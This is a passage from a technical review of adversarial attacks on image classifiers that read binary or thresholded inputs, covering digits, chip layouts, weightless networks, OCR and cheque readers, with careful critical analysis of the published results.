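The same paper contains a direct comparison on still images. Büchel and colleagues trained a convolutional network on binarized MNIST digits, similar to the one that Balkanski and colleagues attacked, and ran their own implementation of SCAR alongside three white-box attacks on 1,000 digits:

| Attack | Access | Success rate | Median flips | Median queries | Median time |
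|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR | Scores | 100% | 7 | 1,175 | 1.14 s |
| SpikeFool | Gradients | 99.9% | 14 | 11 | 0.08 s |
| Probabilistic PGD | Gradients | 99.7% | 23 | 275 | 0.54 s |
| PGD with straight-through gradient | Gradients | 98.9% | 50 | 102 | 0.16 s |

The black-box attack needed half as many flips as the best white-box one. It made about a hundred times as many queries but took only 14 times as long. Time is the fairer comparison because it includes computing the gradients. The median of seven flips comes from a different research group than the original SCAR results and is consistent with them.

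The best white-box attack can never need more flips than the best black-box one, because an attacker with the parameters can also run SCAR on a private copy, with no limit on queries. The comparison shows only that these particular gradient attacks give up some sparsity for speed. The gap might also shrink with different settings, since SpikeFool ran with λ = 2 and a value of 1 gives sparser results. SDA, which measures real flips as SCAR does, would be a stronger attack to compare with SCAR, but its published tests on binary inputs cover only event recordings.

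### Both families on chip layouts

A cleaner test comes from chip design. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?*, attacked networks that check chip designs for hotspots. Manufacturers use light to print a chip's patterns onto silicon, and hotspots are patterns that are likely to print badly. Simulating the printing is slow, so a network is given a binary image of the layout, 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, and predicts whether it contains a hotspot. The imagined attacker is a supplier who wants to pass off a bad design as a good one.

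The attacker may not move any of the working parts, but can add up to 20 more of the small rectangles that layouts contain to improve the printing of nearby shapes. Each rectangle is a block of 1,600 to 3,600 pixels, and adding one flips all of them from 0 to 1.

The black-box attack is a greedy search over every permitted rectangle and position. The white-box attack sums the gradient over each possible rectangle, tests the 180 most promising on the network, and keeps the best. Liu and colleagues included the tests because the gradient is valid only for small changes. The two attacks differ only in whether a gradient narrows the search, so this comparison is much better controlled than the one on digits.

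They tested both attacks on a smaller network, A, and a larger one, B:

| | White-box, A | Black-box, A | White-box, B | Black-box, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99.7% | 99.7% | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Average rectangles added | 5.3 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Average time per layout | 8.6 s | 350.5 s | 45.1 s | 677.3 s |

The black-box attack succeeded at least as often on both networks and used about one fewer rectangle, but it took 41 times as long on A and 15 times as long on B. The white-box attack's shortlist of 180 contained about 11% of the candidates, so it must sometimes have left out the best one. Even so, using the gradient did not lower the success rate on A, the smaller network.

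On the larger network, the difference of almost 8 percentage points is probably real. Liu and colleagues ran the white-box attack on 500 layouts and the slower black-box attack on only 150, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large with samples of those sizes. The figures aren't exact, however, since no whole number of successes out of 150 comes to 99.7%.

They attribute the black-box attack's higher success to its exhaustive testing of every position, which they say guarantees the highest possible success rate. The testing guarantees only the best choice of the next rectangle. As with single pixels, choosing the best rectangle each time doesn't always produce the best set.

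Unlike changes to a digit, added rectangles can improve a layout enough that the network's new answer is correct. Liu and colleagues simulated the altered layouts and found that 77% to 87% of the apparent successes were still hotspots. If only these are counted, the success rates on the larger network are about 66% for the white-box attack and 73% for the black-box one. Even before the attacks, each network missed more than a quarter of the hotspots.

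### When gradients mislead the tester

A black-box attack is also a useful check on white-box results, because a network can have uninformative gradients and still be easy to fool. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* contains an example, though with colour images. The target was a spiking network trained on adversarial images to make it more robust. When each pixel value could change by at most 2/255, a version of PGD using PDSG fooled the network on only 10.7% of images, while Square Attack, a black-box method that changes random square patches, fooled it on 44.8%. At a limit of 8/255, the white-box PGD attack did better, with 62.2% against 56.5%.

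Liu and colleagues tried to defend the smaller network by retraining it on altered layouts that the white-box attack had produced. After two rounds, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 37.2%, with no loss of accuracy. The retrained network may really be more robust, or its gradients may just be less useful for picking the right 180 candidates. The exhaustive black-box attack would have distinguished the two, but they tested the retrained networks only with the white-box attack.

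Some classifiers have no gradients at all, and there a black-box attack is one of the few options.

### Comparisons nobody has made

The main gap is in event data, since none of the three studies of it discussed here ran a black-box attack on binary recordings. Büchel and colleagues tried SCAR only on still digits, and the SDA paper used black-box attacks only on colour images. Liang and colleagues left black-box attacks for future work. They mention an earlier trial-and-error attack that flipped a spiking network's inputs directly, but its designers demonstrated it on only one example.

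An attack that uses gradients from a substitute model would fall between white-box and black-box attacks. The attacker could use the substitute to make SDA's shortlist and then test the candidates on the real target, which would take a few hundred queries instead of hundreds of thousands. Liang and colleagues found that fewer than 12% of adversarial images computed on ordinary networks worked on spiking networks of the same structure, which gives reason to doubt this approach. However, they used still images with adjustable pixel values, and a shortlist only has to contain some useful pixels, which is easier than fooling the target outright.

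Newer attacks that limit the number of changed pixels could also alter the comparison. Sparse-RS, the random search that beat even white-box attacks on several classifiers of ordinary images, uses one query per proposed change regardless of the input's size. Among gradient attacks, sparse-PGD learns separately which pixels to change and by how much, and σ-zero replaces the count of changed pixels with a smooth approximation that it can minimise. All three were designed for greyscale and colour images. A binary pixel can only be flipped, which should make the problem easier for sparse-PGD, but both gradient attacks pass through intermediate shades and would need some form of rounding.

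A researcher with a copy of the network could feasibly test greedy search on N-MNIST. At 1,000 queries per second, a greedy attack making 171 flips would take a little over an hour per recording, or less than five days for the 100 recordings on which SDA needed a median of 171. If greedy search needed far fewer flips, as SCAR did on still digits, the test would finish sooner and would show that SDA's figures overstate how many flips it takes to fool these networks.

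## Experiments on greyscale images that are thresholded first

The attacks described so far edit the binary image itself. An attacker who can edit only the greyscale image can flip only the pixels close enough to the threshold. Suppose grey values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the threshold is 0.5, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1. A pixel at 0.45 can rise to 0.55 and turn white, while one at 0.2 can rise only to 0.3 and stays black.

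An L∞ limit restricts how far each pixel can move, but not how many pixels change. If 20 pixels are close enough to the threshold to be flipped, the attacker can flip any combination of them, which gives about a million possible binary images. Under an L2 limit, each flip adds to the total distance. Moving a fully black pixel to the threshold takes a change of 0.5, so flipping n of them takes an L2 distance of 0.5√n. A limit of 1.5 allows nine such flips and a limit of 3 allows 36, or more if some of the pixels are already grey.

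### Early evidence that binarization protects

In 2018, Schott and colleagues compared a plain convolutional network for MNIST digits with one that thresholds its input at 0.5. They ran many attacks on each network and kept the smallest successful change for every digit. They also attacked the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, then the leading defence against L∞ attacks:

| | Plain | Thresholded | Adversarially trained |
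|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Accuracy, L∞ up to 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% |
| Accuracy, L2 up to 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% |
| Accuracy, up to 12 changed pixels | 19% | 38% | 0% |
| Median L∞ | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Median L2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Median changed pixels | 9 | 11 | 4 |

Thresholding raised accuracy under the L∞ limit from 0% to 64% without any special training. Adversarial training gave higher accuracy at 0.3, the limit it was designed for, but the median perturbation needed to fool the classifier was 0.34 with either defence.

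Under the L2 limit, the thresholded network did slightly worse than the plain one. A likely reason is that the threshold can enlarge the attacker's changes. If the attacker moves a black pixel to 0.5, the plain network receives a grey pixel, while the thresholded network receives a white one for the same L2 distance.

Schott and colleagues found the same trade-off in a very different classifier, which learns to generate images of each digit and picks the class that best explains the input. Adding a threshold and slightly adjusting the class scores raised its accuracy under the L∞ limit from 8% to 77%, but lowered it under the L2 limit from 80% to 39%.

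In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) found higher L∞ robustness on black-and-white digits than on the original greyscale ones. They rounded the pixels of MNIST images to 0 or 1, trained networks adversarially on the results, and then let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3, which could turn it grey. Accuracy under attack was 98.1% on the rounded digits and 95.1% on the originals. Another training method, which also proves an upper limit on the error rate an attacker can cause, gave limits of 3.00% on the rounded digits and 37.70% on the originals.

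These conditions are easier than those of a real scanner, because the rounded digits have no borderline pixels. A black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so thresholding the image again would undo the attack. Ding and colleagues did not add a second threshold, but their networks could learn to approximate one.

They looked for other explanations, including the distance between classes. They reduced the contrast of the rounded digits until the classes were as close together as in a blurred version of MNIST. The network still withstood the attack on 98.6% of the digits, compared with 91.3% of the blurred ones. The gap between black and white probably matters more than the distance between classes. Even with reduced contrast, black was at about 0.09 and white at 0.91, too far apart for changes of 0.3 to make them overlap.

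Thresholding photographs reduces accuracy without an attack much more. Ding and colleagues pushed every colour value in CIFAR-10 to 0 or 1, which raised the accuracy of adversarially trained networks from 43.2% to 79.7% under attacks limited to 8/255. But the accuracy of ordinary networks without an attack fell from 95.0% to 80.3%. Edge detection on pictures of clothing also raised accuracy under attack, from 65.3% to 86.6%, and lowered accuracy without an attack from 92.7% to 88.3%.

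Thresholding can also erase changes that a person would notice. A stroke added at a grey level of 0.45 may make a reader see a different digit, but the threshold removes the stroke and the classifier returns the original label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives examples of this on MNIST. Its thresholded model withstands L∞ changes of up to about 0.5, but some pairs of images that people label differently become identical after thresholding.

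Later papers still proposed thresholding as a defence that needs little computation. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) put a step function in front of MNIST classifiers and reported better L∞ robustness with less training time than adversarial training needs. *Exploring the role of Input and Output Layers* tested attacks that don't use gradients and reported that 61% of the Gaussian noise attacks and 93% to 99% of the others failed against a thresholded network.

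Those failure rates are hard to interpret because the study has no undefended network for comparison. The Boundary Attack, one of those tested, starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Without a limit on distance, it should nearly always succeed, yet it failed 93% of the time. An attack counted as failed if the model still classified the finished image correctly, which suggests that some attacks were run without the threshold, and that it was applied only to the finished images.

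### Protection or hidden gradients

A threshold also hinders gradient attacks because its slope is zero almost everywhere. The attack has no direction to follow, even if a small change to the image would fool the classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that many published defences owed their apparent robustness to this effect. Seven of nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference relied on hidden gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

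One of the six was thermometer encoding, which compares each colour value with several thresholds instead of one. With ten levels, spaced 0.1 apart, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six. The encoding is a row of steps, so it hides the gradient in the same way. The attack works around this as follows:

1. Encode the image and run the network on the real code, so that the output and the loss are exact.
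2. Compute the slope of the loss at every bit of the code. This is possible because everything after the encoding is an ordinary network.
3. Pass these slopes back to the image as if each step were a ramp with slope 1 above its level and 0 below it. For a value of 0.66, this adds up the slopes of the first six bits.
4. Move every value slightly in the direction that should raise the loss, keep it within the limit, encode the image again and repeat.

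(The paper says that rounding the ramp down gives the encoding, but the definition requires rounding up.)

The ramps are inexact, but over many steps their errors matter less than having a direction to follow. On CIFAR-10 photographs with an L∞ limit of 0.031, the defence's designers measured 50% accuracy under attack, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 0%. When the designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80%, which the new attack reduced to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network easier to fool. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against a weak attack, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one.

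In the designers' own tests, adversarial images computed on a different network had lowered the accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack had left it at 80%. The white-box attack must therefore have been missing changes that would have succeeded.

This criticism applies less to a single threshold on images of written digits. Hidden gradients only make a successful change hard to find, while a pixel too far from the threshold makes some changes impossible. Most pixels in a digit are close to 0 or 1, too far from a threshold at 0.5 for the attacker to move them across it. In a photograph, the colour values cover the whole range. If they were spread evenly and the encoding had ten levels, a change of up to 0.031 in either direction could move 62% of them to a different level.

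Schott and colleagues had also allowed for hidden gradients by attacking the thresholded network with straight-through gradients and with attacks that need no gradients. The remaining 64% accuracy is therefore better evidence than the thermometer results, though it could still be too high because a better attack might exist. The strongest attack they tried under the L∞ limit used only the network's scores, which is a mild version of the same warning sign.

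The dispute over encodings continued. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) attacked thermometer encoding by training substitute networks, which avoids using the encoding's gradient. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposed a defense against the straight-through approach, which assumes that the processed image stays close to the original. The defense processes images in a way that breaks this assumption. This could defeat straight-through gradient estimates, but an attacker who flips pixels and compares scores doesn't need gradients. Thresholding a digit also hardly breaks the assumption, because the digit is already nearly black and white.

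### Classifiers that look up patterns in memory

*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) studies WiSARD, a classifier that has no gradients. The design dates from the 1980s and stores patterns of bits instead of learning numerical weights. It suits devices with little computing power because classifying an image requires only memory lookups.

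WiSARD first turns the image into bits and divides them into groups called tuples, using a fixed pseudo-random assignment. Every class has one memory table per tuple. When the classifier trains on an image of a 3, the bits in each tuple form an address, and it writes a 1 at that address in the 3's table for that tuple. To classify a new image, it looks up the image's addresses in every class's tables, gives each class one point for each address that holds a 1, and picks the class with the most points. The main version in the study has 50 tuples of 48 bits, so a class can score at most 50.

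The bits come from a thermometer encoding. The linear version encodes each pixel in b bits using b evenly spaced thresholds, at 1/(b + 1), 2/(b + 1) and so on. Four bits give thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so a pixel at 0.7 becomes 1110. One bit gives a single threshold at 0.5, which is ordinary binarization. The study can therefore compare a binary image with finer encodings of the same digit.

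A Gaussian version places the thresholds where the training data are dense. If a pixel has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, its four thresholds are at about 0.76, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.84. Raising the pixel from 0.75 to 0.85 then changes its code from 0000 to 1111.

### The certificate

A change to the greyscale image can affect WiSARD only if it takes a pixel across a threshold. Coutinho and colleagues count the thresholds within reach of an attacker with L∞ limit ε:

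H = the number of pairs of a pixel x_j and one of its thresholds τ for which |x_j − τ| ≤ ε

With the four thresholds above and a limit of 0.07, a pixel at 0.34 can move between 0.27 and 0.41, a range that contains only the threshold at 0.4. A pixel at 0.74 can move between 0.67 and 0.81, which contains only the threshold at 0.8. So H is 2 for these two pixels, and at most two bits can change. If H is 0, no permitted change alters the code.

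The certificate extends this to the label. Let q be the number of tuples that contain at least one changeable bit. In the worst case, each of these tuples takes a point from the right class and gives one to its closest rival, so the lead shrinks by 2q. The label is therefore safe whenever

lead > 2q

If the correct class has 41 points, its closest rival has 30, and five tuples can change, the worst outcome is 36 against 35, so the label stays the same. With six changeable tuples, the rival could win 36 to 35. Unlike the smoothing certificates for pixel flips, this proof needs no random copies of the image and applies to the classifier without modification. It covers only the version of WiSARD with exact memory tables.

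Coutinho and colleagues don't report how many digits the certificate covers, but a rough calculation suggests that the number is small. A lead cannot exceed the number of tuples, so the certificate can hold only if fewer than half of the tuples can change. With one bit per pixel and a limit of 0.15, 2.9% of pixels can change. The chance that a tuple of 48 randomly assigned bits contains none of these pixels is 0.971^48, or about 24%. About 76% of the tuples in a typical digit can therefore change, which is far too many for any lead. The share is this high because the tuples are large, and one borderline pixel makes all 48 bits of its tuple count as unsafe.

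For binary images, a more direct way to get an exact answer is to test every combination of the borderline pixels. The 2.9% amounts to about 23 of a digit's 784 pixels, which can produce 8.4 million binary images. Someone with a copy of the classifier could test them all in under two and a half hours at 1,000 per second. This wouldn't work for blurred scans with hundreds of borderline pixels, or for finer encodings at the same limit.

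### More thresholds, more successful attacks

The study's first attack on WiSARD uses the class scores. It picks a pixel at random and changes its value just enough to cross a neighbouring threshold, as long as the total change stays within an L2 distance of 3. The attack keeps any move that reduces the correct class's lead. It also keeps some moves that increase the lead, with a probability that falls over time. This method, called simulated annealing, is meant to keep the search from getting stuck. The attack stops when the predicted label changes or after 5,000 iterations.

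The second attack is a transfer attack. Coutinho and colleagues trained an ordinary network to imitate WiSARD's scores, computed adversarial images on this substitute with four gradient methods, and tried the images on WiSARD. The limit here was an L∞ distance of 0.15. The table gives the results of both attacks on MNIST digits:

| Bits per pixel | Query attack, all images | Query attack, correctly classified images | Transfer attacks |
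|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 60.2% | 3.9–8.7% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 74.9% | 7.1–15.0% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 89.6% | 17.1–31.0% |
| 6 | 95.0% | 94.8% | 23.6–39.7% |

Accuracy without an attack stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%, so the finer encodings brought almost no benefit on clean digits, but they made attacks much easier. The query attack's rates come from 200 images, which means the results for four and six bits differ by only ten images. The rise from 62.0% to 95.0%, however, is too large to be due to chance.

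The L2 limit explains much of the trend. With one bit per pixel, a black pixel has to move by 0.5 to change its code, so the limit allows 36 such changes. With six bits, the first threshold is at 1/7, so the same limit allows 441 changes, although each affects only one of the pixel's six bits.

The settings do not perfectly isolate the effect of the encoding. Fifty tuples of 48 bits hold 2,400 bits, while a digit has 784 bits at one bit per pixel and 4,704 at six. If the tuples stayed the same, each bit fed about three tuples in the coarsest version, and only about half the bits were used in the finest. This difference should have made each changed bit more damaging in the coarse version, so it probably didn't cause the trend.

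The 62.0% for one bit per pixel may greatly understate what a good attack could do. The search's "temperature" starts at 10 and falls by 0.1% per iteration. If the classes' scores total 100 points, the search accepts a harmful move that increases the right class's lead by one point 99.9% of the time at the start, and still 86% of the time after 5,000 iterations. It therefore uses most of its L2 allowance on pixels chosen almost at random. A greedy search with the same allowance would probably do better.

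Random noise had much less effect than the query attack. When Coutinho and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel by 0.1 at random, WiSARD with four bits per pixel kept an accuracy of 94.71%, compared with 94.80% on clean digits. Noise with an L2 distance of 3, the same limit that the query attack used, left it at 93.84%. Spread over 784 pixels, that distance is a typical change of only about 0.11 per pixel, which rarely crosses a threshold, whereas the query attack concentrated the change where it would cross many thresholds.

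BTHOWeN, a related classifier that stores its patterns in compact hashed tables and normally uses the Gaussian encoding, was much more fragile. Random L∞ noise reduced its accuracy from 95.20% to 10.12%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. When Coutinho and colleagues changed only the encoding, from Gaussian to linear, accuracy under the same noise rose to 94.33%. The linear version scored 94.16% on clean digits, about one point lower than the Gaussian version.

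The two encodings had the same number of bits per pixel, so the difference between them came from where the thresholds were placed. In a sample of 100 digits, the noise changed an average of 613 of the 4,704 bits with the Gaussian encoding and 52 with the linear one. Many MNIST pixels near the edge of the frame are black in almost every training image. The Gaussian encoding probably bunches their thresholds close to 0, so a faint grey can cross several at once.

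Coutinho and colleagues also tested how well WiSARD detects intrusions in records of network traffic. The linear encoding was again more robust to random noise. These records aren't images, though, and many of the altered ones may not correspond to any possible traffic.

### Why weak transfer is not robustness

With one bit per pixel, the query attack succeeded on 62.0% of the images, while the transfer attacks succeeded in only 3.9% to 8.7% of cases. These rates are not directly comparable, because the attacks had different limits and the rates were calculated over different sets of images. Under an L2 limit of 3, the query attack could flip any 36 black pixels. The transfer attacks could change every pixel by 0.15, a total L2 distance of up to 4.2, but could flip only the 23 or so borderline pixels in each digit, so each attack could make changes that the other could not. The transfer rates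 also count only images that had already fooled the substitute, which were 89% to 95% of those WiSARD had read correctly.

A low transfer rate shows that one set of images, made for another model, didn't work, but images made for the target may still fool it. In the thresholded network of Schott and colleagues, transfer attacks with L∞ changes of up to 0.3 left accuracy at 85%, while the best attack for each digit reduced it to 64%. On the plain network, transfer attacks alone reduced accuracy to 0%. Testing both networks only by transfer would therefore have overestimated how much the threshold helped.

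The substitute used against WiSARD was a smooth network that took the greyscale image directly, so its gradients carried no information about where the thresholds were. As a result, much of each perturbation fell on pixels that could not cross a threshold. A better attack would skip those pixels and change the rest just enough to flip them. An attacker could estimate the thresholds by changing one pixel at a time and watching the scores. Substitutes trained for the purpose succeeded against thermometer encoding, which is another reason not to conclude much from the failure of one general-purpose substitute.

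The number of pixels within reach doesn't predict the transfer rate well either. Going from four to six bits per pixel raises the share of pixels that can change at a limit of 0.15 from 10.3% to 100%, because the lowest threshold drops to 0.143, which puts every black pixel within reach. Yet the transfer rate of the method that transferred best at four bits rose only from 31% to 36%. An attack has to move pixels across a threshold, and those changes also have to alter the right memory lookups.

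### Protection against direct flips

Thresholding does not protect a classifier when the attacker can submit a binary image directly, as in the attacks of Balkanski and colleagues. Every pixel in such an image is already 0 or 1, so thresholding does not change it.

In Schott and colleagues' experiments, thresholding raised the median L∞ distance of an attack from 0.08 to 0.34, but raised the median number of changed pixels only from 9 to 11. The increase in changed pixels is uncertain, because both pixel medians depend on how well the Pointwise attack searches, and the SCAR attack later fooled a similar network on binarized digits with a median of seven flipped pixels.

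A network that is robust to one kind of change can be more vulnerable to another. The adversarially trained network kept 88% accuracy under the L∞ limit, but changing a median of four pixels fooled it, fewer than half as many as it took to fool the plain network. Its accuracy was 0% when attacks could change up to 12 pixels.

The query attack at one bit per pixel is the closest thing to a test of direct flips on WiSARD. It could flip at least 36 pixels, nearly twice the 20 that Balkanski and colleagues' formula would allow on a digit with 100 white pixels. Coutinho and colleagues do not report how many pixels their successful attacks flipped, so WiSARD may be harder to fool with a few flips than an ordinary network, or most of the attack's flips may have been unnecessary.

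## Tests on text-reading systems in use

Researchers built most of the classifiers discussed so far for their own experiments. Balkanski and colleagues also tested SCAR, their greedy attack along the edges of the writing, on software that people rely on. They attacked Tesseract, a popular open-source text reader that Google sponsors, and cheque-reading software from companies that supply major US banks.

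### Printed words in Tesseract

Tesseract 4.1.1 reads a line of print with an LSTM network. Balkanski and colleagues gave it four-letter English words in black Arial type, size 15, on a white background. It read 96.5% of 1,000 such images correctly, and they picked 100 of the correctly read words at random to attack. An attack counted as a success only if Tesseract misread the image as another word in the English dictionary.

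A single flip was enough for about half of the words. With its full budget, SCAR changed 76 of the 100, turning "race" into "rate", "hail" into "fail" and "moth" into "math". With only 100 words, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 68% to 84%.

The small type probably helped the attack. If size 15 means 15 pixels, the strokes are only one or two pixels wide, and an extra pixel beside the stem of an l may look like part of the crossbar of a t. SCAR turned "lone" into "tone". Twelve-point type scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 50 pixels in size, so flipping one pixel would change much less of each letter. Balkanski and colleagues describe tests with only one font at one size.

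The test dictionary also counted abbreviations as words. The attacked words include "sqrt" and "bldg", and SCAR's successes include "tell" read as "tel" and "aged" read as "ed". In a sentence, these misreadings would look like ordinary errors, so they would be less useful to a forger than "hail" read as "fail".

### Why SCAR fell short of 100%

SCAR and the plain greedy attack had succeeded on nearly every handwritten digit and letter, but printed words were harder. Balkanski and colleagues suggest this is because most combinations of letters are not words, so the nearest different word may be several letters away.

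The paper's list of results doesn't fit this explanation well. Each of the 24 words that SCAR failed to change is within one letter of another English word. "Soft" is close to "sort", "dare" to "date", "game" to "gate" and "news" to "new". The difficulty may lie more in the shapes of the letters, since turning an m into a t means flipping many pixels. The budget was only a fifth of the pixels in an average letter, which at this size is probably fewer than ten flips.

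SCAR's search rule may also be a cause. It picks the flip that most lowers the software's confidence in the right word, whatever the software would read instead. A flip that pushes "soft" towards "soit" can lower that confidence as much as one that pushes it towards "sort", but only the second leads to a valid word.

Pointwise had the highest success rate of the four attacks on Tesseract. Balkanski and colleagues don't explain why, but it may be because Pointwise starts from an image that Tesseract already misreads. If only dictionary words count as mistakes, Pointwise has a valid wrong word before it starts reducing the number of flipped pixels, while SCAR has to reach one in small steps from an image of the right word. SCAR's restriction to border pixels is probably not the main reason for its lower success rate, because the plain greedy attack has no such restriction and its success rate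 was also well below 100%.

SimBA chooses pixels at random, which works poorly for this task. For the word "idle", Balkanski and colleagues plotted the effect of flipping each pixel and found that most flips raised Tesseract's confidence in the right answer. SCAR needed five flips to make Tesseract read the word as "die".

### Two readers on one cheque

A cheque states its amount in figures and again in words. The licensed software has a separate reader for each, and it flags the cheque if their results differ or if either has low confidence. An attack therefore succeeds only if both readers return the same wrong amount. This is hard to arrange because each reader outputs only a few likely amounts, and the two lists may share only the correct one.

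Balkanski and colleagues adapted SCAR to attack both readers and succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 25%). In one case the software read a $401 cheque as $701, and both readers reported confidence of at least 80%.

They call a misreading "high confidence" if each reader gives the wrong amount a confidence of at least 50%. For these cases they report the following averages:

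| Reader | Flips | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in figures | 11.77 | 1,615 |
| Amount in words | 14.85 | 8,757 |

The cheque images were 1,000 pixels wide, so 27 flipped pixels are a tiny fraction of each image. The queries are a bigger obstacle to the attack, which needed about 10,400 across the two readers for each high-confidence success. Each query to the licensed software was expensive.

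The paper gives the high-confidence share as 76.5% of the successful attacks, which is not possible with 19 successes because 14 would be 73.7% and 15 would be 78.9%. Among counts up to 19, only 13 cheques can give an average of 11.77 flips, and 13 also fits the other average, 14.85. Thirteen is 76.5% of 17, so the share was probably calculated from 17 successes instead of 19. If so, 13 of the 111 cheques, or about 12%, ended in a confident misreading. If the failed attacks used as many queries as the successful ones, all the attacks together took about 89,000 queries for each confident misreading.

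The success rate is much lower than the nearly 100% that SCAR achieved on a single network reading handwritten numbers. An obvious reason is that the attack had to fool two readers at once, but the software and the images were different too. Balkanski and colleagues do not report how often they could fool one reader alone, which would have shown how much protection the second one adds.

Other limits make it hard to say what the result means for a bank. The paper doesn't name the products or their versions, so nobody else can repeat the test or check whether the suppliers have since changed the products. The attack relied on the software's confidence scores, which a customer depositing a cheque would not normally see. It also altered digital images, so an attacker would have to substitute them for the phone's camera input. Balkanski and colleagues do not report printing an altered cheque and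 photographing it. They also did not test any other checks a bank makes before paying out.

All six authors worked at Robust Intelligence, a company that sold security for AI systems and so had a commercial interest in showing that such attacks work. They cite losses of more than $1.3 billion from cheque fraud in the United States in 2018, but don't attribute any of these losses to adversarial images.

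### Shading the pixels instead

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, had already attacked Tesseract in a different way, by changing shades of grey. With full access to the network, they made it read words as their opposites, such as "glad" as "sad" or "ascend" as "descend".

At each position along a line of text, the network gives a probability for every character and for a blank. The program merges repeated characters and drops the blanks, so the sequence c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat". The probability of a text t is the sum over all sequences a that reduce to it:

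p(t | x) = Σ_a Π_i p(a_i | x)

For an image x and a chosen wrong text t′, the attack uses gradient descent to find the altered image x′ that minimises

−c · log p(t′ | x′) + ‖x′ − x‖²

The first term rewards the wrong reading, the second penalises large changes, and c sets the balance between them. Song and Shmatikov used c = 20 and 1,000 steps for each word.

They tested 120 pairs of opposites in 16 font styles on Tesseract 4.00 alpha. The program read the word as its chosen opposite 79% of the time in regular Courier and 88% to 97% of the time in the other styles. The rate in regular Arial was 94%, compared with 76% for SCAR in the same font, even though any other word counted as a success for SCAR. Having access to the gradients and being able to use greys probably helped, but the two tests also used different words and versions of Tesseract.

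The average change had an L2 distance of about 3. Tesseract's network uses a scale from −1 to 1, so flipping a pixel changes its value by 2, and a distance of 3 equals just over two flips. If the distance was instead measured on a scale from 0 to 1, it equals nine flips. Either way, the total change is about as small as SCAR's, although this attack spreads it faintly over many pixels.

Song and Shmatikov found that their adversarial images did not fool OCRopus, another text reader, which binarizes its input and so removes almost all of the perturbation. Printing and scanning also made the attack harder. One printed word still fooled Tesseract after scanning, but only with a perturbation at an L2 distance of 14.3, and Tesseract rejects most images with that much noise.

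In *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) hid the adversarial changes in a grey watermark behind the text. Their white-box attack on the text reader Calamari-OCR made it return the chosen wrong text every time. For changes to a single letter, the attack needed 60% less perturbation and 78% fewer iterations than the same methods without a watermark.

Part of this advantage comes from the watermark itself. Calamari read all the clean images correctly, but a watermark with no adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to 6.6% for text in Courier and to 53–77% for the other four fonts. Since the watermark alone often made Calamari misread the text, the attack's main achievement was to control what it read instead.

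Converting the image to black and white with a threshold would probably remove most of the watermark. Chen and colleagues started with a watermark grey of 0.682, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the gradient-based version of their attack could change a pixel by up to 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, a watermark pixel would turn black only if the attack had darkened it by more than 0.182, which is nearly the maximum. They did not test the attack on a reader that binarizes its input.

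### Attacks on newer models

Research published in 2026 covers newer networks but still does not test flip-only attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, from August, tests DeepSeek-OCR, a model that takes a colour image of a whole page and writes out its text. The attacker sees only this text, may change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, and can make at most 181 queries per page.

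The study measures how similar the text is before and after the attack:

ρ = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two texts and M is the total length of the passages that match. An attack succeeds if ρ falls to 0.05 or below. No attack succeeded on any of the nine English pages in the pilot. With so few pages, though, an attack that works on 28% of pages would still fail on all nine about one time in twenty.

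The standard is also so strict that an attack can make a page's output useless without meeting it. On one demonstration page, which isn't included in the pilot's results, the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters because the model kept repeating itself. The similarity was 0.057, slightly too high to count as a success.

Making the model write something specific was harder. The attacks on Chinese pages left the output unchanged. On another demonstration page, the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters but never included the requested phrase. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* presents these experiments as an incomplete pilot, and the researchers had not yet measured how much the output varies when they submit the same clean page repeatedly. The failed attacks are weak evidence of robustness, especially because they used so few queries. SCAR used more than 50 times as many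 on each cheque that it caused a system to misread with high confidence.

The other study, from May, reports much higher success rates. El Khayati, Semma and colleagues (2026), in *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition*, attacked four small networks that classify single handwritten letters from two collections, IFHCDB and AHCD. They added random Gaussian noise, changed square patches with Square Attack, and rearranged pixels with an attack called Pixle. The success rates were:

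| Network | Noise, IFHCDB | Square, IFHCDB | Pixle, IFHCDB | Noise, AHCD | Square, AHCD | Pixle, AHCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 71.5% | 75.7% | 99.98% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 52.2% | 56.0% | 100% | 92.1% | 94.0% | 11.4% |
| ShuffleNet | 70.6% | 74.6% | 100% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| MnasNet | 73.5% | 89.6% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

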